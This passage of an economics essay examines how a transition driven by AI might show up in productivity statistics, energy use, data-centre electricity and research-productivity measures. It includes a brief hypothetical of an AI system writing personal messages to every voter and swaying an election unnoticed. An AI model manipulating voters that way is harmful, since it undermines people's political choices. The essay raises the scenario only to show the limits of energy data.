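| Estimate | AI's contribution per year | Resulting TFP growth | Multiple of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points | 1.0% | 1.1 |
| Filippucci, Gal and Schief (OECD) | 0.25–0.6 points | 1.2–1.5% | 1.3–1.7 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.5–1.3 points | 1.4–2.2% | 1.6–2.4 |

Even the highest estimate is less than three times the average. But all three estimates date from 2024, and AI has become far more capable since, so they are better evidence about the models of that period than about the kind of AI the definition is meant to cover.

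To reach the threshold, TFP growth would have to rise by 1.8 percentage points a year, which would add about 18% to TFP over ten years. Jones and Tonetti estimate that all the work a person could do from a computer is worth about a third of GDP. By Hulten's theorem, halving the cost of that work within a decade would raise TFP by roughly 17%, almost enough to meet the lower end of the definition. That would be a huge change, but many people in the AI industry expect a larger one.

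The theorem is reliable only for small changes, however, because large ones alter the spending shares. In the housing example, builders spend half their money on design. If that share stayed fixed, doubling design productivity would raise output by 41%, but the actual gain is 33%. For a tenfold improvement, the fixed-share estimate is 216% and the actual gain is 82%. Assuming fixed shares overstates large gains when tasks depend on one another, and understates them when buyers can easily switch to whatever has become cheap. Such calculations also start from tasks that people already do, so they leave out new products and faster research.

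### What the American figures show

Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026) reports that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, up from a first estimate of 3.6%. Much of the revision came from a higher estimate of GDP growth. Earlier revisions had been downward. *US Labor Productivity Growth Slows to 1.8% in Q4 2025* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Bureau cut its figure for the last quarter of 2025 by one percentage point, and Quartz (2026) reports another cut for the first quarter of 2026.

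| Quarter | Output per hour, earlier estimate | Output per hour, later estimate | TFP | TFP adjusted for utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Q1 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.2% | −2.1% |
| Q2 2026 | – | 2.1% | −0.3% | −2.2% |
| Q3 2026 | 3.6% | 4.9% | – | – |

These are annual rates. The TFP columns come from the San Francisco Fed, which uses somewhat different data from the Bureau.

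In the first half of 2026, output per hour grew while adjusted TFP fell by more than 2% a year. Technology presumably didn't deteriorate that fast, so the quarterly figures must be very noisy, but they suggest that firms got more output by working their staff and equipment harder. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026) also credits investment and higher utilisation. It puts growth in output per hour at 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5% from 2005 to 2022 and 3.3% from 1996 to 2004.

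Longer averages are more encouraging. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that growth in output per hour rose from 1.5% a year in 2007–2019 to 2.2% in 2019–2025, while TFP growth rose from 0.6% to 1.0%. TFP therefore accounts for a little over half of the improvement. Syverson also thinks the recent pickup in output per hour is present in TFP. Abdelrahman and Foerster are more cautious. In a San Francisco Fed letter on high productivity growth, they find no strong evidence yet of a lasting shift in either measure, though the mixed signals remind them of the early stages of the 1990s surge, before sustained high growth set in.

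It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from AI. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* predicts that generative AI will spread unusually fast and bring a big wave of growth, and its author offers to bet on it. The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* (2026) points to faster growth across the main parts of American business, including a 5.4% rise in output per hour at nonfinancial corporations in the last quarter of 2025. Faster growth alone is not evidence that AI caused it. Syverson notes that Americans were also changing jobs and starting businesses at higher rates as the pandemic eased, which fits the start of the acceleration better than AI does. When he leaves out retail, the link between a sector's use of AI and its productivity gains becomes more than twice as strong, but he admits that dropping an inconvenient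 sector is risky.

If AI adds 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth, as Acemoglu estimated, nobody could detect it in data that change by half a point or more between releases. A contribution of 1.3 points, the top of Aghion and Bunel's range, should be easier to see. But TFP grew by only 0.8% in 2025, so it would have had to fall without AI for the contribution to be that large. The 1.3-point estimate therefore looks too high for 2025, unless the data missed some of the gain because of unmeasured investment.

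The annual TFP figures are provisional as well. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its estimate for 2025 on 19 March 2026, using data from earlier that month, and by 24 March it had lowered output growth for the final quarter from 2.6% to 1.5%. This reduced growth in output per hour for the whole year only slightly, from 2.2% to 2.1%. For the most recent year, the Bureau also uses six broad types of capital instead of its usual 90. Detailed figures take much longer, and the Bureau did not release 2023 TFP estimates for individual manufacturing industries until June 2026. Those estimates showed a decline in 70 of the 86 industries.

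If a transition began in 2026 and the rule required five years of fast growth, the Bureau could not confirm it until about March 2031, and then only with provisional data.

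## What would energy use add?

Output and productivity figures depend on price indexes, and statisticians keep revising them for years. Energy use needs no price index because it is a physical quantity, and a joule is the same amount of energy now as it was in 1900. Energy use also has a fair record as an indicator, since coal consumption would have shown Britain's transition well before productivity did. The main objection is that AI might change a great deal while using very little energy.

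### The case for a physical measure

Muehlhauser quotes the energy scholar Vaclav Smil, who calls energy "the only universal currency" because people have to convert it from one form to another to get anything done. Morris similarly argues that groups of people can master their surroundings only by capturing more energy. On this view, energy use measures how much people can change the material world, whatever changes they choose to make.

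The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev applied a similar idea to alien civilisations in 1964. In the usual version of his scale, a Type I civilisation uses about as much energy as reaches its planet, a Type II civilisation uses the output of its star, and a Type III civilisation uses that of its galaxy. Carl Sagan later made the scale continuous with the formula

*K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6) ÷ 10,

where *P* is power in watts. World energy use in 2025 averaged about 19 trillion watts, going by the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), which puts humanity at 0.73. Type I begins at 10^16 watts, or about 500 times as much. The scale offers a threshold that nobody chose with AI in mind, but it is much too coarse to date a transition. World energy use has grown sixfold in the past 75 years, and that moved humanity up by only 0.08.

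Energy data also arrive quickly. Grid operators meter electricity continuously, whereas the first annual estimate of TFP takes months. Large users are hard to hide, because power lines, fuel deliveries and cooling towers are visible from outside. But the data have gaps. Pakistan's rooftop and off-grid solar capacity grew from 2.1 to 23.4 gigawatts between 2021 and 2025, and much of that electricity never passes through a utility's meter. The Energy Institute also warns that some Chinese refineries don't disclose all the petrol and diesel they make.

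### Fuel, electricity and useful energy

"Energy use" can refer to three different quantities:

| Quantity | What it covers | Latest world figure | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary energy | Fuels and other sources before conversion | 600 exajoules in 2025, an average of 19 terawatts | Depends on how statisticians count wind and solar |
| Electricity | Power that people consume | 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 3.3 terawatts | Leaves out most transport and heating |
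| Useful energy | The heat, motion and light that people actually want | About a third of primary energy | Nobody meters it |

The electricity figure comes from *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. The other figures come from the Energy Institute, which counts only traded fuels and modern renewables. It therefore leaves out food and gathered firewood, both of which Morris includes in energy capture.

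Useful energy is closest to what Smil and Morris have in mind. Primary energy can mislead because it includes energy lost in conversion. A petrol car turns only 12–30% of its fuel's energy into motion, compared with about 77% for an electric car. For electricity, the Energy Institute treats wind and solar power as 100% efficient and estimates that plants burning fuel are 41% efficient. A hundred units of electricity therefore count as 244 units of primary energy if they come from coal, but only 100 if they come from solar panels. A country that switched from coal to solar would seem to use far less energy, even if everyone had as much electricity as before. According to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source*, fossil fuels' 86% share of primary energy likewise exaggerates what they contribute to the economy.

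Small conventions also affect the growth rate. The Energy Institute reports that world energy use grew by 1.7% in 2025, while the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* gives 1.3%. Most of the difference arises because the Energy Institute corrects for the leap day in 2024. Without that correction, its totals imply growth of 1.4%, which is within about a tenth of a point of the IEA's figure even though the two organisations count slightly different fuels. Successive estimates of American productivity differ by much more.

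### How energy and GDP came apart

Energy intensity is the amount of energy an economy uses per unit of output. ESMAP's *Energy Efficiency*, a chapter of a progress report from an energy programme at the World Bank, puts the world figure at 3.76 megajoules of primary energy per dollar of GDP in 2023. Intensity has been falling for decades:

| Period | GDP growth per year | Energy growth per year | Change in energy intensity per year |
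|---|---|---|---|
| Past 75 years | 3.6% | 2.4% | −1.1% |
| 1990–2010 | 3.2% | 1.9% | −1.2% |
| 2010–2023 | 3.1% | 1.4% | −1.8% |
| 2025 | 3.1% | 1.3% | Nearly −2% |

The first row follows from the Energy Institute's estimate that the economy grew 14-fold while energy use grew sixfold. The middle rows use ESMAP's figures and the last uses the IEA's.

Until 1979, fossil fuel use and world GDP grew at about the same rate. The oil shocks of the 1970s then pushed governments and firms to save fuel, and energy intensity, the energy used per unit of output, fell by 3.3% in 1980, the largest one-year fall in data going back to 1965. More efficient engines and power stations and the growing share of services in the economy have kept it falling since. The IEA's *State of Energy Policy 2026* (2026) estimates that a unit of output now takes about 30% less energy than in 2000.

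The decline has been uneven. China's energy intensity fell by nearly 4% a year in the 2010s, by only 0.6% a year from 2019 to 2024, and by more than 3% in 2025. The IEA attributes part of the slowdown to bad weather and a shift towards industry and exports, but says the slowdown needs more research.

In some countries total energy use has fallen while the economy grew. ESMAP reports that Britain's energy supply shrank by 2.5% a year from 2010 to 2023 while its energy intensity fell by 4% a year. Over those thirteen years, energy supply fell by about 28% and output rose by about 22%. The same thing happened more slowly in the United States, Germany, France, Italy and Japan. Someone who judged British living standards by energy use would have concluded that they had fallen sharply. Trade accounts for some of the decline in energy use, because British figures don't include the energy that foreign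 factories use to make goods for Britain. World totals do include it, but they still grow less than half as fast as GDP.

### A thousandfold in 26 years

If world output grew by 30% a year and the energy needed per dollar of output stayed the same, energy use would also grow by 30% a year. It would grow a thousandfold in about 26 years (ln 1,000 ÷ ln 1.3), from roughly 20 terawatts to 20,000. That is a sixth of the roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight that Earth absorbs, and seven years later energy use would equal all of it. If the energy came from nuclear reactors instead of sunlight, Earth would have to radiate about a sixth more heat after 26 years, which would warm it by roughly 10°C.

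Lower energy intensity would help, but at rates seen so far it wouldn't help for long:

| Fall in energy intensity per year | Resulting growth in energy use | Time to reach a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 26 years |
| 2%, about the rate in 2025 | 27% | 29 years |
| 3.3%, the record set in 1980 | 26% | 30 years |
| 10% | 17% | 44 years |
| 23% | None | Never |

The United Nations has a goal of improving energy efficiency by 2.6% a year, and ESMAP says the world has missed it in almost every year since 2010. If people could turn all primary energy into useful energy, they would have three times as much useful energy, enough for only about four years of growth at 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu thought that output could grow about a hundredfold without any gains in efficiency, and growth of 30% a year would reach that limit in less than 18 years.

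Explosive growth therefore has to end within a few decades unless GDP can keep rising without a similar rise in energy use, or industry moves into space. The first is possible in principle, since the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, far faster than the 23% in the table. But as with brass in Wentworth's example, a product that becomes so cheap may soon make up too little of people's spending to keep GDP growing quickly. For measured growth to stay at 30%, people would need to keep finding new things worth paying for that take little energy to provide.

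None of this rules out a few years of explosive growth, which is all that Davidson's threshold requires. Five years of 30% annual GDP growth would multiply energy use by less than four if energy use per unit of GDP stayed constant. Energy data could still help people interpret such growth. If GDP rose by 30% a year for a decade and energy use by only 2%, either the economy would have moved largely into goods that need little energy or the GDP deflators would be wrong.

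### What data-centre electricity measures

Data centre electricity use is much easier to link to AI than total energy use. The IEA estimates that data centres consumed 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and that consumption by AI-focused centres rose by 50%. It expects data centres to consume about 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, roughly 3% of the world's electricity. In the United States, they already account for about half the growth in electricity demand.

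The level of data-centre electricity use is less certain than the trend. The Energy Institute, using data from S&P Global, puts consumption in 2025 at 788 terawatt-hours, over 60% more than the IEA's figure. The two estimates presumably differ in what they count as a data centre or in how heavily they assume the machines are used. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. These gaps are a problem for a measure whose main attraction is that it can be metered. Utilities know how much electricity each large customer uses, but there may be no published total.

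Even perfect energy figures would track the amount of computing, not its value. If AI centres used 50% more electricity while the energy per task fell tenfold, they could have run 15 times as many tasks of the same kind. But users also moved to more demanding work. The IEA says that generating video or running AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Over the past year, major AI companies reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue. Electricity, users and revenue all indicate rapid growth, but at very different rates. Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of AI output starts from electricity, but most of the estimated growth comes from the other data they add.

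A meter records a kilowatt-hour the same way whether an AI system uses it to design a drug, write spam or repeat a failed training run.

### Plenty of power, few chips

China has abundant energy for data centres but is short of advanced chips, partly because of American export controls. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of the country's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images to identify the cooling equipment on each building, calculated how much heat it could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers could draw. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

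The site has about as much computing capacity as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Huawei's main chip at Horinger is about 0.76 times as powerful as an H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 chips are about 2.5 times as powerful.

Power use at Horinger itself may grow faster than computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that between August 2026 and early 2028 the power used by the site's computers will rise by 106%, from 170 to 351 megawatts, while computing capacity rises by 74%.

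Total energy use is also a misleading guide when comparing countries. China uses 27% of the world's energy and the United States 15.6%, but China has only a little over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity against 56 in the United States, by Everlyn and colleagues' count. The gap between their chipmakers is wider still. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly 25 times less computing capacity than Nvidia. Nvidia sells to many countries, so this isn't a direct comparison of China with the United States, but it suggests that chips are the tighter limit. Chip counts are therefore a better first measure of where advanced AI is running, with electricity use as a check.

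### If robots built the factories

Energy data would be most useful if AI's main effect were physical. Suppose robots run mines, smelters and factories that make more robots. TFP leaves out growth that comes from adding machines. GDP should count the new robots as investment, but statisticians would struggle to value machines that a company builds for its own use. Energy use would rise as soon as the smelters started running.

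Energy use could give earlier warning than GDP. Suppose the robot industry doubles every year and uses four times as much energy per dollar of output as the rest of the economy. While the industry is small, its share of energy use is about four times its share of GDP, so it reaches any given share of energy use two doublings, or two years, before the same share of GDP. The factor of four is a guess, but a reasonable one for heavy industry. Even among whole countries, energy intensity ranges from under 2 megajoules per dollar in Britain to more than 5 in Iran and Russia.

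World totals would still be slow to show the change. If the robot industry began with 0.1% of the world's energy use, it would add 0.1 percentage points to growth in the first year and 0.8 in the fourth, which is about as much as growth normally varies from year to year. In the seventh year it would add more than six points, which would be obvious. Data on single regions or industries would show the expansion much sooner.

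Energy use also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to AI. World oil consumption grew by 7.8% a year before 1973, and at that rate it would have reached its 2025 level by the mid-1980s. In 2025 an early monsoon held down demand in India, while a harsh winter raised it in the United States. War closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping in early 2026, and the IEA's *Energy crisis disrupts global demand trends in 2026, underscoring benefits of efficiency* (2026) describes the wider effects. A robot boom that began in a year like that could easily go unnoticed in total energy use.

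### A transition on very little power

AI could transform research, software or politics without using much energy. By the IEA's figures, data centres account for about 0.3% of the world's primary energy, so even a tenfold increase in their electricity use would raise their share to only about 3%.

Judging roughly from the Horinger figures, artificial researchers could double the world's research effort with hardly any effect on the energy statistics. The site can perform about 1.6 × 10^20 operations a second. If a human brain performs 10^15, as Erdil and Besiroglu assume, that is enough for 160,000 artificial workers at about one kilowatt each, before cooling. Ten million of them, about as many as the people who work full-time in research worldwide, would draw around 11 gigawatts, or 0.06% of world energy use. If the estimate for the brain is ten times too low, the share is still only 0.6%,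 and better chips would reduce it.

Persuasion might need even less energy. The IEA calculates that answering all of the world's ordinary internet searches with simple AI text would take less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. An AI system that wrote personal messages to every voter in a large country would not show up in national energy data, even if it decided the election.

The IEA also estimates that faster economic growth due to AI would raise world energy demand by only 1–4% by 2035, because the gains would be largest in rich countries and in office-based services, where extra output takes relatively little energy. Well-understood uses of AI, such as running factories more efficiently, could save about 3% of the energy that final users consume, which might cancel out most of the increase. But the IEA assumes that AI makes existing tasks more productive, so its forecast has little bearing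 on an economy in which robots build more robots.

Someone who agrees with Smil could reply that a change in ideas alone doesn't compare with the Industrial Revolution, and that important discoveries eventually lead people to build things. The second point may be true of most research, but energy use would then rise only after the decisive work was over. Karnofsky's example of AI surveillance is an exception, because it would need little beyond cameras and data centres.

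## Are ideas getting harder to find?

If a discovery can matter long before it affects energy use or output, it makes sense to try to measure discovery itself. Economists do this with research productivity, which is growth per unit of research effort. The best-known finding is that American research productivity has fallen steeply since the 1930s. Newer evidence from patents suggests that researchers are as inventive as ever and that something else is holding back growth.

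### Counting ideas and researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple relationship:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines an idea by its effect, because ideas have no natural unit. One idea is whatever raises productivity by a fixed percentage, so the growth rate of productivity measures the number of new ideas. If 100 researchers used to raise crop yields by 2% a year and the same growth now takes 200, research productivity has halved.

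Bloom and colleagues count "effective researchers" by dividing research spending by the average income of men with at least four years of college. This gives the number of graduates the budget could have hired, although laboratories also spend money on equipment. The theories that the economists test predict that a fixed number of people, using equipment that improves with the rest of the economy, can keep technology growing at a constant rate. Dividing by wages puts spending in the right units to test that prediction. It also gives less weight to less talented researchers, provided that they earn less.

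Computer chips are the paper's clearest example. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, or grown about 35% a year, a pattern known as Moore's law. Maintaining that pace took 18 times as many effective researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. The other industry-wide estimates of the decline range from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on how much of each company's research they count.

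Chips could be unusual, so Bloom and colleagues repeat the exercise for crops, medicine, companies and the whole economy:

| Case | Measure of progress | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1971–2014 | Growth in transistors per chip | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn, 1969–2009, seed research only | Growth in yield per acre | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Corn, 1969–2009, with crop protection | Growth in yield per acre | 5-fold | 12-fold |
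| Cotton, 1969–2009, with crop protection | Growth in yield per acre | 1.7-fold | None (it rose) |
| New drugs, 1970–2014 | Number of approvals | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Cancer, 1975–2006 | Years of life saved | 14-fold | 5-fold |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | Years of life saved | 24-fold | 25-fold |
| Listed companies, over three decades | Growth in sales | 4-fold | 9-fold |
| US economy since the 1930s | TFP growth | 23-fold | 41-fold |

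For the medical rows, the economists estimate the years of life saved by multiplying a disease's share of deaths, the years of life lost per death, and the percentage fall in its death rate. Suppose a disease causes a quarter of all deaths, each death takes away ten years of life, and its death rate falls by 4%. The gain is 0.25 × 10 × 0.04 = 0.1 years per person. Data on spending for single diseases are hard to find, so the economists measure effort by the number of published clinical trials. If they count all publications on cancer instead, research productivity falls by a factor of only 1.2. Cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s and less productive after that.

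The company figures are the weakest, because sales can grow for many reasons besides innovation. The main sample also leaves out decades in which a company's sales shrank. Including them reduces the fall from 9-fold to between 6-fold and 8-fold.

In the economy as a whole, research productivity (TFP growth divided by research effort) has halved about every 13 years. Most of the decline comes from rising effort, which grew 23-fold while TFP growth fell by a factor of less than two. The exact size of the decline is uncertain because the effort figure includes spending on software, books, music and films, and it may miss informal research in the early decades.

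What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews similar studies of other countries. Research productivity has fallen at German companies much as it has at American ones, and faster at Chinese companies. Results for Japanese industries are mixed, and in German information services TFP growth per researcher rose. Lashkari and Pearce (2026) attributed the slowdown in American manufacturing to lower research productivity rather than less research effort. The general decline is well established, though some fields have avoided it for decades at a time.

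### Why steady growth takes ever more researchers

Bloom and colleagues suggest explaining the pattern with an equation from what economists call semi-endogenous growth theory:

growth rate of *A* = α × *A*^(−β) × *S*

As in Erdil and Besiroglu's model of explosive growth, *A* is the level of technology, and its exponent (β here, φ there) measures how much harder each advance makes the next one. *S* is the number of effective researchers, and α is a constant. If β is zero, research productivity is constant, so a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same rate forever. If β is positive, research productivity falls as technology improves.

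For growth to stay constant, *S* has to rise as fast as *A*^β, so

growth rate of technology = growth rate of research effort ÷ β.

Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is about 3.4 for the American economy. If TFP grows by 1.5% a year, research effort therefore has to grow by about 5.1% a year to keep it there. The equation also shows what happens if the number of researchers stops growing:

| Years from now | TFP growth with a fixed number of researchers | Researchers needed to keep growth at 1.5% |
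|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 1 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.7 times as many |
| 20 | 0.7% | 2.8 times as many |
| 50 | 0.4% | 13 times as many |
| 100 | 0.2% | 164 times as many |

As ideas get harder to find, growth slows but never stops, and it needn't slow at all while research keeps expanding fast enough. *Draft for comment*, an essay for the website Roots of Progress, makes this point in response to readers who think the finding proves that stagnation is inevitable.

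A sudden increase in research effort raises TFP growth sharply, but the effect on growth fades. Suppose research effort has been growing by 5.1% a year, triples overnight, and then resumes growing at that rate. TFP growth jumps from 1.5% to 4.5%, three times its old rate, which is the lower end of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' definition of transformative AI. It falls to 3.1% after five years and 2.5% after ten. Growth eventually returns to 1.5%, with technology about 38% more advanced than it would have been. This calculation probably overstates the initial jump, because some of the new researchers would duplicate one another's work.

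The equation also explains why research productivity has fallen so quickly in chips, the field with the fastest progress. Each 1% improvement in chips makes further progress only 0.2% harder (β = 7% ÷ 35% = 0.2), compared with 3.4% for the whole economy. Research productivity in chips still fell quickly because companies kept spending more on chips, which made them improve quickly.

Falling research productivity is therefore a bad sign only if research effort isn't rising enough to make up for it. If a huge expansion of research drove the transition, research productivity could fall faster than ever while technology advanced rapidly, and someone tracking only that measure would wrongly conclude that science was in trouble.

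### Is the decline built into the ratio?

Some critics think that dividing percentage growth by the number of researchers makes a decline in measured research productivity almost inevitable. *What's New Under the Sun* illustrates the objection with a cook who invents one recipe a year. The stock of recipes grows by 10% a year when there are ten but by only 1% when there are a hundred, so the cook's measured productivity falls by nine-tenths even though the cook is as inventive as ever. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why percentage growth should be the benchmark.

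Bloom and colleagues partly concede this, saying that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" But they measure some cases in absolute numbers. For diseases they count years of life saved, because life expectancy tends to rise by a fairly steady number of years per decade, and for drugs they count approvals. Research productivity falls in most of those cases too, so the use of percentages can't explain the decline there.

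"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" tests theories that assume a fixed amount of real resources produces a fixed number of new ideas. Under that assumption, a cook whose kitchen never changed would add the same number of recipes each year, not the same percentage. But as ideas make the economy richer, a fixed share of its income buys more resources, which produce more ideas. The cook's kitchen keeps getting better, so the theories predict that the number of new recipes each year will rise along with the stock, and that prediction fails.

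Nintil, a blog on science and technology, accepts the measured decline in research productivity but doubts the theories offered to explain it. It reworks the chip data using only the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the companies that supply chip-making equipment, which excludes the cost of designing chips. Effective research still rose about eightfold from 1995 to 2015, and adjusting for consumer prices instead of wages gives almost the same result. But research productivity has been falling for as long as anyone has measured it, so perhaps nothing has gone wrong. Nintil quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who thinks people should always have expected exponentially growing inputs to produce steady progress.

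Nintil asks why problems should get harder faster than tools get better. Particle physicists today attempt far more difficult experiments than Marie Curie did, but they have computers and better materials. The semi-endogenous equation describes the net effect of harder problems and better tools but doesn't explain it.

The thresholds that define a transition are all growth rates, so percentages are the right units for them. The objection is stronger against the popular reading of the finding, that researchers have become worse at having ideas or that the good ideas have run out.

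### Are researchers aiming at something else?

The measures of progress may also leave out some of researchers' goals. Seed companies work on resistance to pests and drought as well as on yield, and chip designers care about power use. If researchers have shifted towards these goals, they may be as productive as ever.

What's New Under the Sun calculates how large the shift would have to have been. The share of corn research aimed at yield would have to have fallen by 83–95% since the 1970s, and the share of chip research aimed at fitting in more transistors from 100% to about 5%. Some shift probably occurred, but it is unlikely to have been that large.

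For the whole economy, the measure of ideas is TFP growth, which also changes for reasons other than innovation. This makes it a poor measure of new ideas in any one decade. The problem matters less over eighty years, because TFP growth would have had to rise 23-fold to keep pace with research, and errors of that size are implausible. But the other influences on TFP could still hide a real change in how well ideas turn into growth.

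### What the patents show

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, try to determine separately whether research still produces ideas and whether ideas still produce growth. Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from growth, so they would record a fall in research productivity if either step weakened.

Fort and colleagues use patents to measure ideas. They matched American patents to confidential Census Bureau records that cover nearly all private employers outside farming from 1977 to 2021. Their data on research spending, which nearly tripled after inflation, come from company surveys. Among the surveyed firms, patents per dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their starting level, when they should have fallen if research had become less productive.

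The link between research spending and patents within a given firm also grew stronger. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10% later obtained about 2.5% more patents, compared with about 4.6% more by the 2010s. This is a correlation, since a firm with a promising project may both spend more and patent more. Fort and colleagues reply that this bias would have to keep growing to produce the rise.

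Their remaining test is less favourable to them. They estimate how many patents the average firm obtained in each period after allowing for its research effort, using several measures of effort and of patent quality. Only two of the 18 versions of the test show a clear decline over time. However, one of those two compares ordinary patents with research spending, the comparison closest to the original question.

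The two groups disagree partly because they studied different firms. Bloom and colleagues' company data cover only firms listed on the stock market, and Fort and colleagues also find that patents per dollar ended lower than they began among those firms. Patenting has moved away from listed firms and from manufacturing, whose share of the most original patents fell from 73% to 12%. But the difference in firms can't explain Bloom and colleagues' results on chips, crops or the whole economy, which don't rely on the listed-company sample.

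### What a patent can't show

Firms keep many inventions secret instead of patenting them, and patents vary enormously in importance. *Patents to Products*, by Argente, Baslandze and colleagues, finds that consumer goods firms tend to launch new products after filing patents, but at least half of product innovation comes from firms that don't patent. Unpatented ideas could therefore be getting harder to find even if patented ones are not.

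To account for quality, Fort and colleagues also count how often other firms cite the patents and how many patents are "breakthroughs", meaning their text differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of later ones. Both measures rise relative to research spending over the whole period. Breakthroughs per dollar surged with personal computers and the internet, then fell back, but ended higher than they started. This fits the view that a new field yields many ideas at first and then gradually runs out of them.

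A deeper problem is that the two groups define an idea differently. For Bloom and colleagues, an idea raises productivity by a fixed percentage, whereas a patent may raise it by more or less. If research spending nearly tripled and patents per dollar rose by half, firms were obtaining roughly four times as many patents a year. If each patent had raised productivity by the same percentage as before, productivity growth should have roughly quadrupled, but it stayed about flat. Patents may have become easier to obtain while each one contributed less to productivity.

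Fort and colleagues find that the link between a firm's patents and its growth has become stronger. In 1977–1982, ten percentage points more growth in a firm's patent stock was associated with 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker. By 2012–2017, it was associated with 3.7 points more.

But they measure *percentage* growth in the stock of patents. A firm with 100 patents needs ten new ones to grow its stock by 10%, while a firm with 1,000 needs a hundred. So each additional patent could be worth less and their result would still hold. They accept that more patents don't necessarily mean faster growth in the stock of ideas, but they report that the national patent stock did grow faster over the period. For research productivity to be constant in the sense Bloom and colleagues were testing, the patent stock's growth rate would have had to rise about as much as research spending did, which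 was nearly threefold.

### The growth that patents leave unexplained

If ideas still go with growth, something else must have weakened. Fort and colleagues divide the sales growth of patenting firms into a part that their patents predict, a part that changes in employment predict, and everything else:

| Period | Total sales growth over five years | From patents | From employment | From everything else |
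|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1982 | −5% | 1% | 9% | −15% |
| 1982–1987 | 12% | 4% | 1% | 8% |
| 1987–1992 | 27% | 2% | 6% | 19% |
| 1992–1997 | 11% | 1% | 5% | 6% |
| 1997–2002 | 15% | 4% | 7% | 4% |
| 2002–2007 | 10% | 3% | −1% | 8% |
| 2007–2012 | −6% | 2% | −5% | −3% |
| 2012–2017 | 6% | 2% | 5% | −1% |

The contribution of patents is small but always positive. The last column drops from 19% to slightly below zero, which is the basis for saying that growth, not ideas, has become harder to find. The results for sales per worker are similar, as average growth after allowing for patents has declined since the early 1990s.

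The decline looks less dramatic in the full table. The last column was lowest in 1977–1982. The peak in 1987–1992 is partly due to the Census Bureau starting to collect data on finance in 1992, and the figures for 2007–2012 include the financial crisis. A real weakening since the 1990s remains, but it covers a fairly short period.

The last column doesn't show the cause either. Fort and colleagues suspect that firms now benefit less from one another's ideas, perhaps because the largest companies have become better at keeping rivals out. But the column's values would also fall if other firms could still use new ideas and found them less useful, which is close to what Bloom and colleagues believe.

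### Harder to find or harder to sell?

An essay in the magazine Asterisk sides with Fort and colleagues and blames markets. In its hypothetical example, seed companies keep breeding better varieties, but farmers don't buy them because they are wary of the risk. Yields would stagnate, and research productivity would appear to fall even though the breeders were doing excellent work.

The essay's main evidence is about which firms grow. Suppose one firm produces $150,000 per worker and another $100,000. If the more productive firm's share of the workforce drops from 60% to 40%, average output per worker drops from $130,000 to $120,000, even though neither firm has become less productive. Ryan Decker and colleagues found a change of this kind in American data. The average firm's productivity kept growing as before, but less productive firms gained market share. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates attribute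 most of the loss of dynamism to firms no longer catching up with the leaders in their industry, for reasons that are still unclear.

This could explain part of the recent slowdown in growth, but it doesn't explain the long fall in research productivity well. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, but only 1.7-fold after the 1980s. The earlier fall, about 24-fold, therefore came before most of the loss of dynamism and mostly before Fort and colleagues' data begin.

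The fall in research productivity for chips and drugs is also hard to explain as a problem with selling new products. A new chip's transistor count doesn't depend on how many customers buy it, and regulators approve a drug before most patients can use it.

Bloom and colleagues have made a strong case that a given percentage improvement takes far more research than it used to, but they haven't shown that the supply of ideas is running out. They mention other possible causes, including research that established companies do mainly to defend their position, and cuts in basic science.

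### If ideas surge and output doesn't

The dispute affects what to expect if AI began to do researchers' work. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if the only constraint is a low return per researcher, adding enough researchers will bring rapid growth. If the constraint is instead in turning ideas into growth, many more ideas might change output very little.

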